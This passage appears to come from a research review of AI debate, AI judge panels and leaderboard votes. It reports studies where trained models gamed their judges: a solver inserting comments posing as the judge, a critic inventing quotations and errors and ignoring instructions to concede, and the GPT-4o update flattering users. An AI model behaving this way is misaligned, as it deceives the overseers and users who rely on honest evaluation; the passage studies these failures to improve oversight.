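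Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. On panels of seven copies of the same judge, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of panel appears to come from how judges in the minority responded to pressure.

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
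|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three different judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven different judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

On panels made up of copies of the same judge, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to give in than a lone judge with the wrong one. On mixed panels, a lone judge with the wrong answer was more likely to give in, although for panels of three this reversal could be chance. Requiring three copies to reach a unanimous decision lowered accuracy, which fell from 92.6% to 81.9% among panels whose majority had started with the true belief.

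Copies of one model are an extreme case of judges who share an outlook, and the result fits the theory that extra judges add little when they think alike. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. But the mixed judges differed in both model and background, so it isn't clear which difference helped. Their disagreement was also artificial, because the instructions told them what to believe, and some may have followed those instructions instead of weighing the arguments.

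### Were expert judges any better?

The four experiments that compared debate with consultancy used very different people as judges.

| Experiment | Human judges | Before or without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19, mostly student debaters | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 selected and trained recruits | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people with known views on COVID-19 | 63% | 60% | 70% |
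| Carro and colleagues | Online participants, one debate each | 41% | 49% | 58% |

Judges who had practised were the most accurate. This suggests that practice helps, but these judges also had marked quotations from a story that contained the answer, while the others had to assess real scientific claims. Michael and colleagues' student debaters did no better than Khan and colleagues' recruits on questions from the same collection. Belonging to the debating community may not make judges more accurate, or the recruits may just have heard better debates.

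None of these experiments randomly assigned insiders and lay judges to the same AI debates. The closest substitutes come from Barnes and colleagues, who informally changed their judges, and Liu and colleagues, whose participants rated their own experience. Neither study shows that insiders do better, but neither could have detected a moderate advantage. Barnes and McPartlon put lay and experienced panels in the same room, but their debaters were people and their motions had no known answer.

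### How debate can help while style still changes verdicts

Khan and colleagues got good results when they counted how often the right side won, while Liu and colleagues got worrying ones when they measured how much a side's chances changed with its style. Both results can hold because good arguments and good presentation can affect the same verdict, so judges can often pick the right side and still be easily influenced by style.

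Average accuracy may not reveal the influence of style. In the detective debates, each technique helped the accuser of the real culprit as often as the accuser of the innocent suspect, so the verdicts it corrected roughly balanced the ones it made wrong. Judges found the culprit 51% of the time in the original debates and 52% of the time in the rewritten ones.

These scores are also close to a coin toss, so the right side had little advantage in the detective-story debates even before anyone changed the style. A better test would apply the same techniques to debates that the right side usually wins. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, using a technique multiplied a side's odds of winning by about 1.44. If the same figure applied to a judge who is right 70% of the time, the wrong side's use of a technique would reduce the right side's odds from 2.33 (0.7/0.3) to 1.62 (2.33/1.44), or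 roughly a 62% chance of winning.

| Illustration: right verdicts when neither side uses a technique | Right side uses it | Wrong side uses it | Each does so half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 64% | 46% | 55% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 69% |
| 90% | 93% | 86% | 90% |

The last column hardly differs from the first, so a study that mixed the two cases would show debate working as well as before. The right side also still tends to win against a polished opponent when its advantage is large. But in close cases like the first row, a technique can turn a small advantage for the right side into a small disadvantage. A majority of eleven such judges, erring independently, would then be right only about 39% of the time, which is less often than a single judge.

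The calculation assumes that a technique changes the odds equally in easy and hard cases and helps both sides equally. The second assumption may be wrong, because Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. If the same is true in a debate, jargon helps the side with the weaker case more, so its effects don't cancel out even when both sides use it.

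How often this would happen depends on how debaters argue. Liu and colleagues' debaters used jargon and fallacies because they were told to. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote different versions of each argument, and the debaters gave the one it predicted a judge would prefer. Neither group of debaters adjusted their arguments in response to the human judges' verdicts.

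## Training runs and public votes: what systems learn from their judges

In a training run, the model adapts to the verdicts of a judge, which is usually another AI model. Chatbot companies also get public feedback through votes and ratings, but it arrives more slowly and they have less control over who judges.

### Mathematics before a weaker AI judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and did not change during training. The researchers had the right answers, but in the main runs they used them only to measure accuracy. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), assigned debaters a right or wrong answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues' model could give any answer, so training could change its answers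 as well as its arguments.

In the version without an opponent, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. The judge gave eight separate verdicts, and the model's reward was the share that favoured the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

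Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop training.

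Averaging eight verdicts did not correct the judge's systematic errors. Slower learning may explain some of the stability in the debate runs, which adjusted the model in steps a quarter of the size and used only half of each batch to train the solver.

### The habits that won

Without a critic, the solver learned to write in an authoritative tone, rely on shortcuts and declare some problems faulty. It also learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's writing must have caused this change, because the judge stayed the same throughout.

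Adding a critic largely removed these habits from the solutions, but the critic developed its own. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of the problem. In most runs the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because the reward for winning had overridden the instruction. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training gradually overrode that instruction too, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before.

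The critic also exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. In early experiments with no word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues say they mostly don't mind what the critic says, since only the solver's first answer goes into use. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth is. Even so, they found its bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws discouraging.

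Two further experiments suggest why persuasion is so easy to learn. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. A judge may make the same mistake on many problems, but each problem needs its own solution. In the other experiment, they trained only the critic, using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well but was slow to learn how to bring the judge to the right verdict, so a lack of knowledge was not its main obstacle.

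### Extra turns for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the weakened judge had nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge had with a critic and no reply. In earlier tests, the reply had not helped the normal judge.

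The arguments got worse when the judge was weakened. The critic invented quotations and errors, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after the solver's reply than it did when there was no reply.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). In that experiment, the solutions also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The problems were easier, and the model could solve most of them at the start. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to limit the model's reasoning artificially.

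A solver's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because it can improve as long as correct solutions win more often than wrong ones. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject 60% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions but still accepts them at four times the rate of wrong ones, so training still favours them.

Whether the critic has to train alongside the solver is less clear. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. A model wrote 50 solutions to each problem, a weaker model scored them as the judge, and the team calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the highest-scoring of several. On ten programming problems, this raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the fall in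 accuracy. Picking the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference.

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that was not trained was no better than no critic. The results may differ because picking the best of ten or twenty solutions applies much less pressure than a full training run. Arcadia Alignment also raises this possibility, and its main results cover only 28 problems.

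### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when a critic helps, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this setup with consultancy. The judge could see the whole problem, and no speaker had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

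The scores average the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. The last two columns cover the correct verdicts the team reviewed and show how often the judge had checked the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
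| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic claimed. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objection as if it were testimony. All five debating models were better at checking answers than at finding them, so that ability alone does not explain the difference between the pairs.

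Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards bad work. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, although they had helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. Elasky and colleagues only labelled finished answers, so a rebuttal could not influence what the model learned.

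Five pairs are a small sample, and the two conditions were always present or absent together. The gain for the first pair also halved, to 7.3 points, when the judge had simpler instructions. The same team's June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes the dividing line as a minimum level of ability in the judge. That would fit Irving and Askell's early guess that debate works only above some threshold. Either way, the successful judges knew less than the critics but enough to check them. If that holds for people, a lay judge who can't check any of a specialist's claims would gain little from hearing a second specialist.

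### Panels of AI judges share their mistakes

Developers often add more AI judges, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli's nine judges, which were worth about two independent votes, together did worse than the best one alone on two further sets of questions, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Their shared mistakes also leaned in one direction, which a debater could exploit. In about half of the cases that all nine got wrong, they labelled two sentences contradictory where most people saw no contradiction.

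Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that better judges can have more of their mistakes in common. The judges picked the better response in each of 400 pairs for which the researchers had trusted labels.

| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five smaller open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
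| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and the five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the second row come from different companies, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as the Gemini models did. Adding the weaker models to the six leading ones made the panel more independent and slightly better, but the three strongest still did better by themselves.

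On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models had little advantage, the mixed panel of eleven did best, at 71.3%. But the three strongest models averaged 71% individually, so even there the panel was barely better than a single strong model.

Judges that work in different ways can make similar mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two models that return only probabilities, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three that can reason before answering. When Jev was wrong but most confident, the reasoning models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

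The researchers counted any difference from the human ratings as a mistake. On every set of answers rated on a graded scale, the AI judges agreed with each other more than with the human raters. This may be because they share a misjudgment, or just because they use the scale differently from people.

Letting AI judges confer does not reliably make them more accurate. In *SLMJury*, panels of small models became less accurate in every configuration after debating among themselves, though Carro and colleagues' mixed panels improved. None of these panels faced a system trained to persuade them.

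### Votes on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 and now run by LMArena, lets anyone type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models by giving each a strength π, chosen so that

P(model *i* beats model *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

fits the votes as closely as possible. A model twice as strong as its opponent should win two votes in three.

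Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million of these contests and found that a few companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions really differ, the company also ends up choosing the one that voters like most, which resembles Arcadia Alignment's procedure, but with the public as judge.

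Meta had tuned one of its entries for this contest. In April 2025 the operators said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the ordinary version, Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the newsletter AI News. Meta described the customised version as optimised for "conversationality", which does not explain what voters had liked about it.

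Singh and colleagues ran a more controlled test by training one small model on three data mixes, with Arena data making up none, 30% or 70% of each. The model's win rate on difficult Arena prompts rose with that share, from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its scores on a general multiple-choice exam were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gains were largely specific to the Arena. The test doesn't show that voters prefer worse answers, because GPT-4o judged the answers in place of voters and an exam may miss real improvements in conversation.

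Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed several of the figures. It put the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%, because the lower figure left out models such as Llama. It also argued, according to the technology site The Decoder, that if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

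That defence is reasonable if the leaderboard is meant to measure what people like. It is weaker if readers take the ranking as evidence of which model is right, since voters may not know the answer to their own question. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, arguing that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. Singh and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish that. About 7% of the prompts in December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month, so a model can learn what Arena users ask about without becoming more persuasive.

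Kenton and colleagues found that the model learned to exploit their AI judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it saw one at a time, even though a good solution could expose a bad one. This was a preliminary experiment on mathematics, so people who vote between two answers may be different.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

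The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. The ratings are a plausible cause, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results from removing one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much they contributed.

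Specialists and the public also disagreed about this model before its release. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

The testers were insider judges, experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written standards for model behavior, which discourage flattery. They also spent a long time with each model, whereas a thumbs-up is usually a reaction to one answer. Users also had a personal stake, because the flattery was about them. Most users liked being agreed with, so a larger sample of them would not have corrected that bias.

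This is only one case, and it is well known because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had doubts about an update that proved harmless. The testers also did not identify the problem clearly. Some were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery. User feedback after the release helped alert OpenAI within two days, so the public could recognise the problem even though its thumbs-up ratings had not shown it.

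### Did different judges teach different habits?

The evidence only partly supports the expectation that systems learn narrow tricks from a single unchanging judge, and length, confidence and flattery from a broad public. Posing as the judge is a good example of a narrow trick. It spread to nearly every solution because it worked on one model, and most human readers would presumably find it odd. Kenton and colleagues did not report testing the finished solutions on other judges, so it isn't known how narrow the trick was.

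Length and confidence do not distinguish human judges from AI judges. The clearest case of a system learning to write more in order to win involved an AI judge, as did the examples of authoritative tone and emphatic capitals. People can also teach confidence. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Kenton and colleagues, found that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

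Flattery has the strongest link to the public, but the comparison with the AI judge is unfair because a solution to a mathematics problem offers little chance to flatter, and the AI judge was not the person asking for help. A model trained on an AI judge's opinion of personal advice might also learn to flatter. The GPT-4o update also used several rewards, so users were not its only judges.

The voters also differed from the general public. Singh and colleagues note that Arena users are disproportionately software developers. In one set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Such a group may have its own conventions, as competitive debaters do.

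None of these runs trained a model on the verdicts of human specialists alone. The closest human parallel to such training is the debating circuit, where Baldwin and Elasky disagree about whether insider judges made the arguments better.
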